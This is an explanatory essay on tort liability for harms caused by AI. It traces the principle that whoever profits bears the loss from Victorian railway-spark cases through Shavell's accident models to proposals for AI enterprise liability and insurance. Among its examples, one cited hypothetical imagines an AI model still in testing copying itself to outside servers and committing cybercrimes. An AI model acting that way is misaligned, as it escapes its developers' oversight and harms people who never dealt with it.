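# Making those who profit from AI pay for its harms: liability, insurance and incentives for safety

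## The idea that whoever takes the profit should bear the loss

Tort law is the part of private law that decides when someone who has harmed another person must pay for it. One old idea in tort law is that whoever profits from a risky activity should also bear the losses it causes. This idea took its modern form in the age of steam, and it matters again because of artificial intelligence. According to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 law review article by Ramakrishnan, the companies that build the most capable AI systems face little regulation in the United States before they release a model. For now, the main legal control on them is the common law of torts, which judges develop case by case.

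An English case of 1880, *Powell v Fall*, states the idea plainly. A steam traction engine, a locomotive that ran on ordinary roads, threw sparks that burned a haystack beside the highway, although its crew had taken all reasonable care. The owner argued that an Act of Parliament on road locomotives protected him, but Lord Justice Bramwell, in the Court of Appeal, disagreed. He reasoned that the farmer should not bear the loss, however much the engine earned. If it earned enough to cover the damage it did, the owner could pay and still make a profit. If it did not, the public was worse off for having it and its use should stop.

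If an engine makes £100 a year before paying for any damage and burns £60 worth of hay, it should run, and its owner should pay the farmers £60. If it burns £150 worth, it should not run, and an owner who has to pay for the hay will choose not to run it, even without a judge's order.

Bramwell had held this view for more than twenty years. *Railway Sparks* (Wilde, 2019), a history of English litigation over locomotive fires, traces it to an 1858 case in which sparks destroyed eight acres of woodland. Bramwell held the railway company liable even though it had done everything practicable to make its engine safe. In 1862 he added that a railway ought to be able to pay its expenses, and that a burned wood is one of them. By then, a higher court had reversed his 1858 ruling because Parliament had authorized the railway's locomotives and the company had used them with every precaution. So a farmer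 whose hay caught fire could recover damages if the engine ran on the road, but usually had to prove carelessness if it ran on rails.

The idea is much older than the steam engine. Lawyers often cite it as a Latin maxim, *ubi emolumentum, ibi onus*, or "where the benefit lies, there lies the burden". The Digest, the emperor Justinian's sixth-century collection of Roman legal writing, contains the reverse principle, that the advantages of a thing naturally go to the person who bears its disadvantages. Roman lawyers applied this to matters such as sale, where a buyer who carried the risk of loss before delivery also kept any gain. The idea was only later applied to accidents that harmed strangers.

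Factory accidents revived the maxim in France. According to *Le droit des accidents du travail au XIXe siecle*, a history of French accident law, courts had long treated the labor contract as an agreement in which the worker accepted the dangers of the job and the employer, by promising a wage, was freed from responsibility for them. In the late 1890s, the jurists Raymond Saleilles and Louis Josserand helped develop a different theory, later called *risque-profit*. Under it, a person who creates a risk for profit must answer for the resulting harm, whether or not anyone was at fault. The underlying idea, as Fournier (2012) puts it in *Essai sur le risque professionnel en droit social*, is that a body injured for the profit of industry must obtain reparation. A French statute of April 1898 required employers to pay injured workers a fixed compensation without proof of fault. A variant of the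 theory, *risque créé*, holds people liable for the risks they create even if they don't profit from them, which would matter for a developer that gives its AI model away.

Bramwell did not go as far as the French. *Compassion Without Compensation* (Raw, 2013) argues that he used the common law to stop injured employees from recovering damages. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because the owner of the haystack had agreed to nothing, while a worker had taken a wage that arguably already paid for the danger, as the French courts said. It is doubtful that a Victorian factory hand's wage did so. But modern law still distinguishes strangers from people who have struck a bargain, and an AI company's paying customers are in a different legal position from someone who has never heard of its product.

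### Fairness and incentives

The maxim contains two claims, and people who invoke it often slide from one to the other.

One argument for this idea is about fairness. Keating (2001), in *The Theory of Enterprise Liability and Common Law Strict Liability*, states the principle that anyone who makes money by exposing others to danger should pay for the resulting accidents, because burdens should go with benefits. This principle doesn't depend on how anyone will behave afterwards, so, as Keating notes, a court could make those who run an activity pay for its accidents even where nobody expects them to take more precautions as a result.

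The incentive claim is a prediction that people who gain from an activity will choose the right precautions out of self-interest if they also pay for its harm. Keating (1997), in *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*, summarizes a history by the legal scholar George Priest that divides this prediction into three parts. Manufacturers who pay for all the accidents their products cause would take every precaution worth its cost, sell the right amount, and do a desirable amount of safety research. Priest traced all three to an assumption that manufacturers have far more power than consumers over whatever makes a product dangerous. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer can vary by product.

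A policy can satisfy either the fairness claim or the incentive claim without satisfying the other. Suppose every AI developer bought insurance at one flat price, and the insurer paid every victim in full. The companies that profit would bear the losses through their premiums, which might satisfy someone who holds the fairness claim. But a careless developer would pay no more than a careful one, and so would have no financial reason to change. Suppose instead that developers paid the treasury a fine equal to the harm they did. They would have a financial reason to be careful, but the victims would get nothing. Evidence that a liability rule compensates people is therefore poor evidence that it makes anything safer, and only the incentive claim bears on whether developers will spend the right amount on safety.

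Judges have mostly relied on fairness. Keating cites James Henderson's study of published opinions in product cases, which found more fairness arguments than efficiency arguments, although judges who argued from fairness had more trouble explaining why it supported the result. Historians disagree about which claim Bramwell had in mind. A. W. Brian Simpson thought his motive was the ethical belief that a company enriches itself unjustly if it profits without paying for the damage it does. Wilde finds it unrealistic to exclude economics altogether, because Bramwell's interest in the subject is well documented, but considers his judgments too inconsistent to credit him with an economic program.

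Lawsuits over railway sparks also provided an early and rather messy test of the incentive claim. In 1900 a farmer named Twinch sued the Great Western Railway over six acres of burned oats. Two locomotives pulled the train, and witnesses saw sparks only from the leading one. The second had an extended smokebox, which reduced sparks. The company had tried out the device for six years and fitted it to a tenth of its fleet. The judge told the jury that railways abroad had adopted such equipment to "protect their own pockets", because they had to pay for fires regardless of fault, and that British companies lacked the same motive. Twinch won. A year later, in a similar case, the railway's experts replied that foreign trains, gradients and fuels were different, and the jury found for the company.

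The comparison with other countries was weaker than the judge in Twinch's case supposed. French railways faced something close to automatic liability, but the French state also required equipment against sparks, so the benefit may have come from the regulation. American railroads fitted spark arrestors early even though they were liable only if fault was proved. They burned wood, which throws more sparks than coal, and crossed dry country where a fire could spread for miles. Strict liability seems to have encouraged railways to prevent fires, but other pressures could do so too.

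Full compensation can also make victims less careful. The economist Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that a farmer who is sure of full payment for burned crops has no reason to keep them away from the railway line. France dealt with this by banning new haystacks and thatched roofs within twenty metres of the track.

### The vocabulary

The economist Arthur Pigou used damage from railway sparks to illustrate what economists now call an externality, a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people outside the transaction and so is missing from its price. Suppose a retailer rents an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) to maintain its website, and the agent, mistaken about where it is working, wipes the appointment records of a clinic that has no dealings with the retailer. The clinic's loss is an externality because neither the rent for the agent nor the price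 of the retailer's goods includes it.

Two quantities determine how often this happens. The care level is how much precaution is taken each time an activity is carried out, such as making the agent ask a person before it deletes anything. The activity level is how much the activity is done, such as the number of tasks that agents perform in a year. If one task in a million wipes a stranger's records, ten million tasks will wipe about ten sets of records. More care would lower the rate per task, and running fewer tasks would also reduce the total. Bramwell's test in *Powell v Fall* concerned the activity level, because he took it as given that the crew had been careful and considered whether the engine should be running at all.

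Under negligence, an injurer pays only if it took less than reasonable care. The clinic would have to show, for example, that a reasonable developer would have built in the check before deletion, which can be hard to prove. In a Scottish case that reached the House of Lords in 1893, a railway had fitted its engine with an improved blast-pipe and no spark arrestor. Nobody could say whether the two would work well together, because the company had never tried them together. Wilde observes that the railway companies had no duty to run such trials, while the people suing them had neither the expertise nor the money. The clinic would have much the same difficulty proving what further testing of a large AI model would have revealed.

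Strict liability removes that problem. An injurer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, so the developer would owe the clinic for its lost records no matter how thorough the testing was. The clinic would still need to show that the agent did the damage.

Product liability makes sellers pay for injuries caused by defects in a product's manufacture, design or warnings. The clinic might argue that an agent able to delete records without confirmation has a defective design. Keating describes a broader rule, enterprise liability, which makes a business pay for the accidents typical of its activity as a cost of doing business, even without a defect or fault.

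### Who gains from an AI model

It was easy to identify who took the profit when one man owned one traction engine, but the profits from an AI model are spread more widely. Ramakrishnan describes frontier AI as dominated by a handful of developers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Several of them work closely with cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which supply computing power. Together these firms are spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

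The developer collects subscriptions and usage fees. Its investors gain if the company's value rises, and ordinary company law limits their loss to what they put in. A cloud provider earns money from the computing whether or not the developer makes a profit, and some providers are also investors. The deployer is the business that uses the model in its own product or operations. In the example, this is the retailer, which gains by spending less on maintaining its website. Users gain whenever the help they get is worth more to them than its price. Some of the benefit also reaches people who never use the model, through cheaper goods or a medical discovery that others can build on.

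This scattering is a problem for Bramwell's method of comparing the damage with what the owner earns. A developer might run at a loss while its users and the wider public gain a great deal, and making it pay for all the harm could then shut down something worth having. Bramwell knew this argument from the railways, and he acknowledged that they benefited the public. He answered that failing to charge them for the woods they burned would undermine the case that they did. That answer works well only if fares and freight charges capture most of the benefit.

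The two claims also apply to different people. Fairness gives everyone who gains some reason to contribute, including the user who saved an hour and the investor who has never seen the code. An incentive is useful only if it applies to someone who can reduce the harm. The developer can retrain the model and the retailer can restrict the agent's access, but a shareholder with a few hundred dollars in the company can do very little.

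### From a harm to a safety budget

In the summer of 1835, sparks from a locomotive on the Leicester and Swannington Railway set fire to a farmhouse and several other buildings. George Stephenson, the most famous railway engineer of the day, was a director and shareholder of the company. He told a parliamentary committee, somewhat ruefully by Wilde's account, that he had had to pay part of the damages. Part of the loss therefore fell directly on someone able to prevent the next fire.

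For a modern AI developer the route has more stages. Somebody first has to notice the harm and trace it to a model. The clinic may know only that its records have gone. The victim then has to bring a claim, and will do so only if the likely award justifies the cost and trouble of a lawsuit. Ramakrishnan reports that US courts are now hearing the first large group of tort cases over general-purpose models, many of them about chatbots and suicide. Next, a court has to find the developer liable under one of the rules above. Finally, the developer has to pay, which it cannot do in full if the damages exceed what it owns.

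Harm goes uncompensated when victims don't claim, claims fail or judgments go unpaid, and these effects compound. If half the victims claim and half the claims succeed, the developer pays for a quarter of the harm, even if it pays every judgment in full. A company that considers only the damages it pays would then value a precaution that prevents $4 million of harm at $1 million.

The last two stages, insurance and the safety budget, lie outside the courtroom. When an insurer pays the damages, they affect the developer mainly through its premium, the price of the insurance. The premium gives the developer a reason to become safer only if doing so lowers it. Someone inside the company must then recognize that another month of testing would cost less than it would save in premiums and damages, and must have the authority to delay a release for it.

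## How liability turns expected harm into spending on safety

Economists use a standard model of accidents to study how much a company chooses to spend on safety. Much of the model comes from Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) and his 1987 book on the subject.

The model starts from a very favorable case in which courts make no mistakes, lawsuits cost nothing, and everyone is risk-neutral, meaning they treat a 10% chance of losing $100,000 the same as a certain loss of $10,000. It also assumes that the victims are strangers to the company and can't protect themselves.

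Suppose a developer is about to release an AI model that might cause one large accident. Let x be the developer's spending on precaution, p(x) the probability of the accident, and h the harm it would do, in dollars. More spending lowers the probability, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The expected harm is p(x)h, so a 1% chance of a $1 billion accident is an expected harm of $10 million. Efficient care is the x that minimizes the total cost, x + p(x)h.

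At that point, one more dollar of precaution prevents one dollar of expected harm. In symbols, −p′(x)h = 1, where p′(x), a negative number, is the change in the probability of harm for each extra dollar. The developer should spend the next dollar if it would prevent two dollars of expected harm, but not if it would prevent only fifty cents' worth.

The table gives an illustration with made-up figures, in which an accident would do $1 billion of harm and the developer has four options.

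| Spending on precaution | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Total cost | Developer's cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2% | $20m | $20m | $20m |
| $5m | 1% | $10m | $15m | $15m |
| $10m | 0.3% | $3m | $13m | $10m |
| $20m | 0.1% | $1m | $21m | $20m |

The first $5 million spent on safety prevents $10 million of expected harm, and the second $5 million prevents another $7 million. The final $10 million prevents only $2 million. So $10 million is the efficient amount, even though it leaves a 3 in 1,000 chance of a billion-dollar accident and spending more would reduce that chance. Spending the full $20 million would make sense only if the accident did more than $5 billion of harm.

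The shape of this curve is much less certain for a real AI model. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, assumes that the avoidable cost of accidents falls as a power of the amount of safety-training data, much as models' other errors fall when they train on more data. With n units of data, that cost is b/n^β, where b is the size of the penalty for errors and β measures how easily the model learns. The best amount of data then grows in proportion to b^(1/(1+β)). If β is 1, a developer facing penalties four times as large should buy twice as much data. Tsoy applies this only to fairly small errors, such as toxic output or unqualified advice, and it is hard to see how anyone could fit such a curve to a catastrophe that has never happened.

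### Strict liability and negligence

With no liability, the developer in the table spends nothing on precaution, because it costs the developer money without saving it any. Under strict liability, the developer must pay $1 billion if the accident happens, so its own expected cost for each option equals the amount in the total cost column. It chooses to spend $10 million out of self-interest, so the court only has to measure the harm.

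A negligence rule leads to the same spending. Suppose the court sets the standard of reasonable care at $10 million. A developer then has to pay for an accident only if it spent less than that. The last column of the table shows that $10 million is again the cheapest choice. The economist John Prather Brown proved in 1973 that both rules lead to efficient care if courts set the standard correctly.

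The standard of care is difficult to set correctly. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) describes a test that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, under which a party is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. By this test, a developer that spends only $5 million on safety is negligent, because another $5 million would have prevented $7 million of expected harm. A developer that spends $10 million meets the standard. But to apply the test, a court has to know how much each precaution lowers the risk, and even the developer may not know that.

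The effect of a court's mistake depends on whether it sets the standard of care too low or too high. If the court sets the standard at $5 million, the developer spends $5 million and stops. If the court sets it at $20 million, the developer ignores the standard and still spends the efficient $10 million, because that spending plus the expected cost of paying for accidents comes to only $13 million. But Shavell (2005) finds in *Liability for Accidents* that companies tend to take too much care when they can't predict what a court will demand, because a little extra spending is cheap protection against a mistaken verdict.

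Courts can't observe some precautions. Shavell's example is how often a driver looks in the rear-view mirror, and an AI developer's equivalent might be how attentively its staff read their test results. Negligence gives a company no reason to spend money on such precautions, while strict liability does, because the company avoids paying damages for any accident it prevents. Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, expects courts hearing negligence claims to consider whether an AI company used well-established safety practices, but not whether it was reasonable to build that kind of system at all, given the state of safety knowledge.

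### Whether to release at all

Whether to build or release a system is a choice about the activity level, and strict liability and negligence lead to different choices. After the developer has spent its $10 million on safety, the release still carries $3 million of expected harm, so its total cost is $13 million. Suppose it would earn $12 million before any spending on safety. The release isn't worth having, because it costs more than it earns. Under strict liability the developer bears the full cost and cancels the release. Under negligence it pays only the $10 million, so it goes ahead and makes $2 million, while strangers can expect to lose $3 million.

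Shavell gives a similar example of a person who gains 40 from doing something once, 20 more from a second time, 9 from a third and 2 from a fourth. Taking reasonable care costs 3 each time and still leaves 10 in expected harm to others. The person stops after two times under strict liability and after three under negligence. With no liability, the person takes no care and does it all four times.

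Liability changes how much people buy from a company by changing its prices. If taxi drivers owe nothing for accidents when they drive carefully, their fares can leave out the cost of injuries to pedestrians, so people take too many rides. Under strict liability, fares rise by the expected cost of those injuries, and people take fewer rides.

How much this matters depends on how much danger remains after reasonable care. Much more remains when blasting with explosives than when mowing a lawn, which is one argument for applying strict liability to blasting. However, courts usually apply strict liability only if an activity is uncommon as well as dangerous. Shavell (2018) rejects this restriction in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*. Under the restriction, a dangerous AI model might fall outside strict liability just because millions of people use it.

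Product liability may not fill the gap, even though lawyers often call it strict. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how it has moved toward negligence for design and warning defects, where a victim must show that a reasonable alternative design existed or that the seller failed to warn adequately. A developer with the best available design and clear warnings could then owe nothing for accidents that still happen, and would have no reason to consider them when deciding how much to sell.

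The clinic could also have reduced the harm by keeping a second copy of its records, but like Coase's farmer, it has less reason to do so if it is sure of compensation. Courts can deny compensation to careless victims under a defense known as contributory negligence. But Shavell proved that no liability rule based on the two sides' care can also lead both to the right level of activity. Each side would have to bear the entire loss, which is impossible when one compensates the other. In principle a fine would work better, because the injurer would pay the state and the victims would bear their own losses. Strict liability is preferable to negligence when limiting the injurer's activity matters more than limiting the victim's. That seems to be the case here, since the clinic was only keeping a list of appointments.

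### When only some of the harm leads to payment

So far we have assumed that the developer pays whenever the law makes it liable. Now suppose it pays for only a fraction q of the harm. Under strict liability it then minimizes x + qp(x)h, so it counts only that fraction of the harm that a precaution prevents.

If the developer in the table pays for 60% of the harm, its four options cost it $12 million, $11 million, $11.8 million and $20.6 million, so it chooses the second and spends $5 million on safety. If it pays for only a quarter of the harm, the options cost it $5 million, $7.5 million, $10.75 million and $20.25 million. It then spends nothing on safety, and the chance of an accident is back at 2%.

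The drop is this abrupt partly because the developer has only four options. It spends the efficient $10 million as long as q stays above about 71%, and nothing once q falls below 50%. On Tsoy's smoother curve with β at 1, a developer that paid for a quarter of the harm would buy half the efficient amount of safety data. Negligence preserves the incentive to spend somewhat better, because $10 million of care frees the developer from all liability. The developer will spend that much if it would otherwise pay for more than half the harm.

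Small harms are especially likely to go uncompensated. Shavell gives the example of a harm of 100 that is certain to happen unless the injurer spends 1 on a precaution that cuts the chance to 1%. If suing costs 200, no individual victim has a reason to sue, so the injurer never takes the precaution. A credible threat of a lawsuit would have prevented nearly all the harm at very little cost. Shavell cites estimates that the American liability system uses up a dollar or more in legal and administrative costs for each dollar a victim receives.

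Courts can restore the incentive by raising damages from h to h/q. The developer then pays h/q with probability q, which averages h. If q is a quarter, the damages for a $1 billion accident would be $4 billion. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that the chance of escaping liability should be the ordinary reason for punitive damages, which are awards on top of the victim's loss. A company that dumps toxic waste at night should pay more than the harm it does because it will often not be caught, but a company whose accident everyone can see should pay only for the harm. Their view conflicts with American law, which puts weight on the defendant's wealth and how reprehensible their conduct was.

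The multiplier depends on q, which is hard to estimate because a judge sees only the case that reached court and has to guess how many similar ones did not. If courts quadruple damages for accidents that are bound to come to light, a developer that spends an efficient $10 million on care expects to pay $12 million for $3 million of expected harm. It would cancel any release worth less than $22 million, although those worth more than $13 million do more good than harm. A billion-dollar accident is usually conspicuous, so the multiplier seems better suited to small losses scattered among many people. The US Supreme Court also regards punitive damages of more than about ten times the victim's loss as constitutionally suspect, but if only 5% of harms led to payment, full deterrence would require nineteen times the loss.

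### Buyers and strangers

If the agent had wiped the retailer's own records instead of the clinic's, the retailer could have switched to another developer or demanded compensation under its contract, options the clinic doesn't have. Weil argues that these options give AI companies some reason to protect their users even without liability.

The protection can be complete if buyers are well informed. Suppose all the harm in the table falls on the developer's customers, who know exactly how risky each developer's model is. If the developer cut its spending from $10 million to $5 million, its customers would face another $7 million of expected harm and would pay $7 million less for the model. The developer would save $5 million but lose $7 million in revenue, so it keeps spending $10 million even though it isn't liable to its customers for the harm.

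Customers rarely know that much. Shavell considers diners who know how often restaurants in general cause food poisoning but can't tell a clean kitchen from a dirty one. A restaurant that pays for better hygiene can't charge more for its meals, so all restaurants take too little care. The diners at least eat out less, because they know the average risk is high. Here, either negligence or strict liability would get restaurants to clean their kitchens.

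If diners also underestimate the average risk, they eat out too often, and only strict liability corrects that. Under negligence, restaurants take reasonable care, but the remaining risk falls on diners who don't appreciate it. Under strict liability, the price of a meal includes the cost of the remaining harm, so diners buy the right number of meals whatever they believe. Shavell notes an exception for risks of death. Money can't compensate a person for dying, so someone who underestimates such a risk will still take more of it than they would want to.

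The same differences exist among people who use AI. A bank can test a model before it signs a contract, while a teenager talking to a chatbot knows very little about how it compares with others. Even informed customers may not pay for the full value of safety. In Tsoy's model, one developer supplies several competing companies, which bear the cost when the AI misbehaves. The developer invests in safety because it can charge these companies more for access to a safer AI. But it must bargain over the fee, so it receives only part of what its safety work is worth to them and may invest too little.

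If the harm in the table fell on strangers and there were no liability, a developer that spent $10 million on protecting them would have higher costs than competitors that did not. It could charge more for its model only if its customers cared enough about strangers to pay for their safety.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives examples of both kinds of accident. In one, a company uses a coding agent that introduces a bug into an important platform and causes a widespread shutdown. In the other, an AI model that is still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes. The company in the first example can switch to another developer, but the cybercrime victims can't respond that way because they aren't customers. Trout, who works for an AI insurance firm, concludes that liability is generally more important for accidents like the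 second. In practice, a single accident can be of both kinds, since a shutdown that starts with a customer may spread to people who have no dealings with the developer.

### What has to be true

Strict liability produces efficient care and an efficient activity level only if damages cover the full harm. With a legal cap of $600 million, the developer in the table would spend $5 million on safety, the same as if it paid for 60% of the harm. Courts also set damages too low when they leave out losses that are hard to measure, such as a shop's future profits after a fire, and Shavell suggests using rough estimates instead. Exact figures for each victim are often unnecessary, because a developer can't know in advance whose records its agent will wipe, so the average loss gives it the same incentive.

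Victims must also be able to prove what caused their loss. Suppose 100 clinics lose their records in a year, 40 because of a developer's agent and 60 for other reasons, and nobody can tell which are which. Courts traditionally require a probability above 50%, so the developer pays for none of the losses. If its agent had caused 60, it would pay for all 100. Courts could instead make the developer pay each clinic in proportion to the probability that its agent caused the loss. It would then pay 40% of 100 losses, which equals the harm it did. If it halved the losses its agent caused, there would be 80 in total and its share would be 25%, so it would pay the equivalent of 20. This gives the developer the right incentive, but only if the court can work out its share.

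Liability gives a developer enough reason to spend on safety only if the developer can pay for the harm it causes. If an accident would cost its victims $1 billion, a company with less than that can't lose as much as they would.

The developer must also estimate the risk correctly. If it thinks every probability in the table is a quarter of its true value, it will spend nothing, just as it would if it expected to pay for a quarter of the harm. Trout considers overconfidence a particular danger in a young industry with many venture-backed startups. Weil argues that liability works well despite deep disagreement about AI risk, because companies pay for the harm that actually occurs and nobody has to agree on the size of the risk beforehand. This helps legislators and courts, but the developer still has to use its own estimate to decide on its spending before any harm occurs. If accidents are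 common, a developer that underestimates the risk will soon learn of its mistake from the bills. If the chance of an accident is 2%, 98 out of 100 developers that spent nothing would see no accident and might conclude that they had been right.

Finally, the developer has to capture most of the benefit of what it does, or strict liability may stop releases that are worth having.

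## Enterprise liability: charging a business for the accidents of its activity

Enterprise liability goes further than product liability, because the victim doesn't have to prove a defect or fault. American states first adopted the rule for employers. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, count 43 states that introduced workers' compensation between 1911 and 1921. Like the French statute of 1898, these laws give injured workers fixed compensation without proof of fault, in exchange for giving up their right to sue.

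According to *The Original Understanding of Strict Products Liability* (Pushaw, 2025), the laws rested on two arguments. The first was that injuries were a cost of doing business, which the employer should carry like any other. The second was that the employer could pass that cost on to its customers, each of whom would pay very little. In the 1930s reformers tried and failed to extend the scheme to car accidents.

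### From factories to products

People hurt by products had much less protection. A buyer could claim under a warranty only against the business that had sold them the product, which could disclaim the warranty. Anyone else had to prove negligence, which meant showing what had gone wrong inside a factory they had never seen.

In 1944 the California Supreme Court decided *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Company*, brought by a waitress who hurt her hand when a bottle exploded. The majority let her recover damages under negligence law. Justice Roger Traynor agreed that she should win, but argued that the manufacturer should pay even if it had not been negligent. Pushaw notes that as late as 1960, Traynor was the only judge who had endorsed this approach. By the mid-1970s it was the law in about forty states.

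George Priest's 1985 history attributes that speed mainly to three law professors. Fleming James argued that accident losses should move from injured people, who were mostly poor, to large companies that could spread them through insurance or prices. Friedrich Kessler argued that mass producers dictated their contract terms, so courts should not treat small-print disclaimers as bargains. William Prosser combined these ideas into a rule that judges could apply.

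The courts then moved quickly. In 1960 the New Jersey Supreme Court, relying on Kessler and James, held a car dealer liable to the buyer's injured wife, although she had signed no contract. In 1963 Traynor's opinion for a unanimous court in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* made manufacturers strictly liable in tort for injuries caused by defects. A year later Prosser persuaded the American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law judges often follow, to adopt the same rule. He cited forty cases as proof of a trend, but when Priest checked them two decades later, he found that only three clearly supported it.

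*Greenman* still required a defect, so it fell short of full enterprise liability. Priest thought the drafters of the 1964 rule had in mind manufacturing defects, such as a bottle that leaves the factory cracked, and that courts later stretched it to cover designs and warnings. His critics dispute this, and also say he credited professors with changes that owed more to politics and trial lawyers. Pushaw sides with Priest on both points.

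Priest wrote a history of enterprise liability but disapproved of the theory. *Products Liability As Enterprise Liability* (Keating, 2017) recounts that he thought its premises led unavoidably to absolute liability. If a manufacturer is always better placed than a consumer to prevent an injury and to insure against it, there is no obvious reason to limit its liability to injuries caused by defects, and the maker of a good sharp knife should pay for every cut finger. Anyone who wants to apply enterprise liability to AI has to decide where liability ends.

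### Another doctrine with the same name

Lawyers also use "enterprise liability" for a rule that treats several linked companies as one, so that a victim of one company can collect from the others. This rule is largely unrelated to charging a business for the accidents of its activity, but without it, that charge may have no effect.

In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 New York case, a taxi had run down a pedestrian. The owner had divided his cabs among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance the law required. The court would not hold him personally liable just for this arrangement. It distinguished him from the other nine companies, which a court might treat as parts of a single enterprise.

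An AI company could use a similar structure. Suppose a parent company owns a model and collects the profits, while a subsidiary with $1 million in assets operates the agents. If an agent does $50 million of damage, the victims can ordinarily collect only from the subsidiary. Even if the law made the subsidiary pay for every accident, careless or not, the group would still have no more than $1 million at stake. The 2022 article *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* extends the idea of joint liability beyond corporate groups. It would treat the doctors, the hospital and the maker of a diagnostic system as a common enterprise, since a patient may be unable to tell which of them caused the error.

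### Logue's three conditions

In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (March 2026), Logue argues for the broad version of the rule, but only for physical injuries. Manufacturers and deployers would pay for all such injuries that arise from the use of AI systems, including self-driving cars, medical AI and robots. He would limit the rule with three conditions, which he would apply to any product or service.

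The first is that the business must be the cheapest cost avoider, meaning the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost among those a financial incentive can influence. A patient might prevent a wrong diagnosis quite cheaply by asking for a second opinion, but patients are left out of this comparison if no plausible incentive would get them to ask.

The second condition is that consumers don't respond to the risk themselves. Logue argues that they often don't, because they misjudge risks and because their health and disability insurers charge them the same premium whatever AI products they use.

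The third is that the residual risk, meaning the accidents that still happen after everyone has taken worthwhile precautions, must be insurable. This requires accidents to be more or less independent of one another. Suppose 100,000 people use a household robot, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $100,000 injury in a year. The manufacturer can expect about 100 injuries a year and will rarely see more than 130, so it can add roughly $100 a year to the price and be fairly sure of covering them.

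Financial advice fails this last condition. When the stock market falls, an AI adviser's clients all lose money in the same week, however good the advice was. An adviser liable for those losses would in effect be selling insurance against a crash, and could not pay when one came. Logue would leave financial and legal AI to existing law, with a heightened duty of care, a duty of loyalty to the client and strict liability for failures of execution, such as buying a thousand shares when the client asked for a hundred.

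The line between physical and financial harm does not match the third condition perfectly. Copies of one AI model share its flaws, and a bad update could make every car in a fleet misread the same road sign on the same morning. The resulting injuries would be physical but correlated, like losses in a financial crash. The condition seems sound for ordinary accidents but doubtful for the worst ones.

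Logue proposes a federal statute modeled on workers' compensation. A schedule would fix the payment for each kind of injury, covering pain as well as financial loss, and an agency would decide claims. Victims could no longer bring state tort claims for covered injuries. The clinic whose appointment records the agent wiped would get nothing under the statute because nobody was physically hurt, unless perhaps a patient fell ill after missing treatment.

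A schedule makes claims cheaper to settle, but like a legal cap on damages, it weakens the incentive if the amounts are too low. Under New Jersey's 1911 law, for example, the family of a man who earned the national average wage and was killed at work would receive payments worth about $1,840, or two and a half years of his income, according to Fishback and Kantor. Most such men would have earned far more had they lived.

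Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, reject a single rule for AI accidents. They would use negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation, depending on the application and the type of harm. Ramakrishnan defends negligence. Sie, in *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation*, objects that strict enterprise liability abandons the purpose of tort law, because a patient whom nobody has wronged has no claim in tort. But Sie also proposes a no-fault compensation program for medical AI injuries, so the dispute with Logue is partly about terminology.

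### Insurance that ignores what people buy

Logue's point about health insurers comes from *The First-Party Insurance Externality* (1990), which he wrote with Jon Hanson. They set out to correct economists who assumed that first-party insurance, which pays the policyholder's own losses, leaves people's incentives intact. They compare such insurance to diners who agree to split the bill evenly, so that each orders something more expensive than they would if paying alone.

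The effect on safety can be large. The developer in the earlier table kept spending $10 million on safety because cutting that to $5 million would have lost it $7 million in revenue from well-informed customers. Suppose health insurers cover 85% of the harm and charge everyone the same premium. Customers would then bear only about $1 million of the extra $7 million of harm, so they would pay only about $1 million less for the model. The developer saves $5 million by making the cut, so it goes ahead, and by the same reasoning it then cuts the other $5 million. The insurers pay for most of the harm and recover the money from all their policyholders, including those who have never used the model.

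Enterprise liability would make the price of a model include the cost of its accidents, so customers would take that cost into account even if they knew nothing about AI safety.

Hanson and Logue based their claim about insurers on insurance policies and interviews with people in the industry. Some insurers asked whether an applicant smoked or went hang gliding, but those that asked about smoking did not ask how much or which brand. Most group health plans didn't charge smokers more. No insurer gave a discount for owning an iron that switched itself off. Studying the safety of every product and finding out who used it would have cost an insurer too much, whereas a manufacturer already knows a good deal about its own product.

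This evidence is more than thirty years old, but a later change in American law strengthens the argument. Since 2014, health insurers have been able to vary premiums for individuals and small employers only by age, location, family size and tobacco use. Even an insurer that knew exactly which AI products were dangerous could not charge these customers more for using them. Car insurance is a partial exception, because its premiums depend on the driver and the vehicle. But an article from the Cato Institute argues that medical and disability insurers and taxpayers bear much of the cost of car accidents, and proposes shifting that cost to the manufacturers.

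Priest replied that health insurance gives patients some reason to avoid injury by making them pay part of each bill, while a court award comes with no such deductible. Hanson and Logue answered that a lawsuit has one built in. Someone with a $10,000 loss, an 80% chance of winning and $3,000 in legal costs can expect to recover $5,600, and so bears $4,400. A typical group health plan of the time would have left the same person to bear $1,500. This answer works less well for Logue's later proposal, because an agency that pays nearly every claim promptly would remove most of that deductible.

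### Paying twice for the same injury

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, also starts from health insurance but takes a much less favorable view of strict liability. Geistfeld is the reporter, or lead drafter, of the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, the role Prosser had for product liability in 1964.

Many tort scholars favor strict enterprise liability for AI because the systems are opaque, which makes negligence or a defect very hard to prove. Proof may be even harder when developers control the evidence. Chan (2026), in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, points out that developers of medical AI can design both its recommendations and the record on which a later finding of liability depends. Geistfeld accepts that strict liability might make AI safer where fault is hard to prove, but he objects to the cost of paying for injuries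 through a company's liability insurance when the victims already have their own insurance. Companies pass the cost of liability insurance on in their prices, so the people the rule is meant to protect end up paying for both policies.

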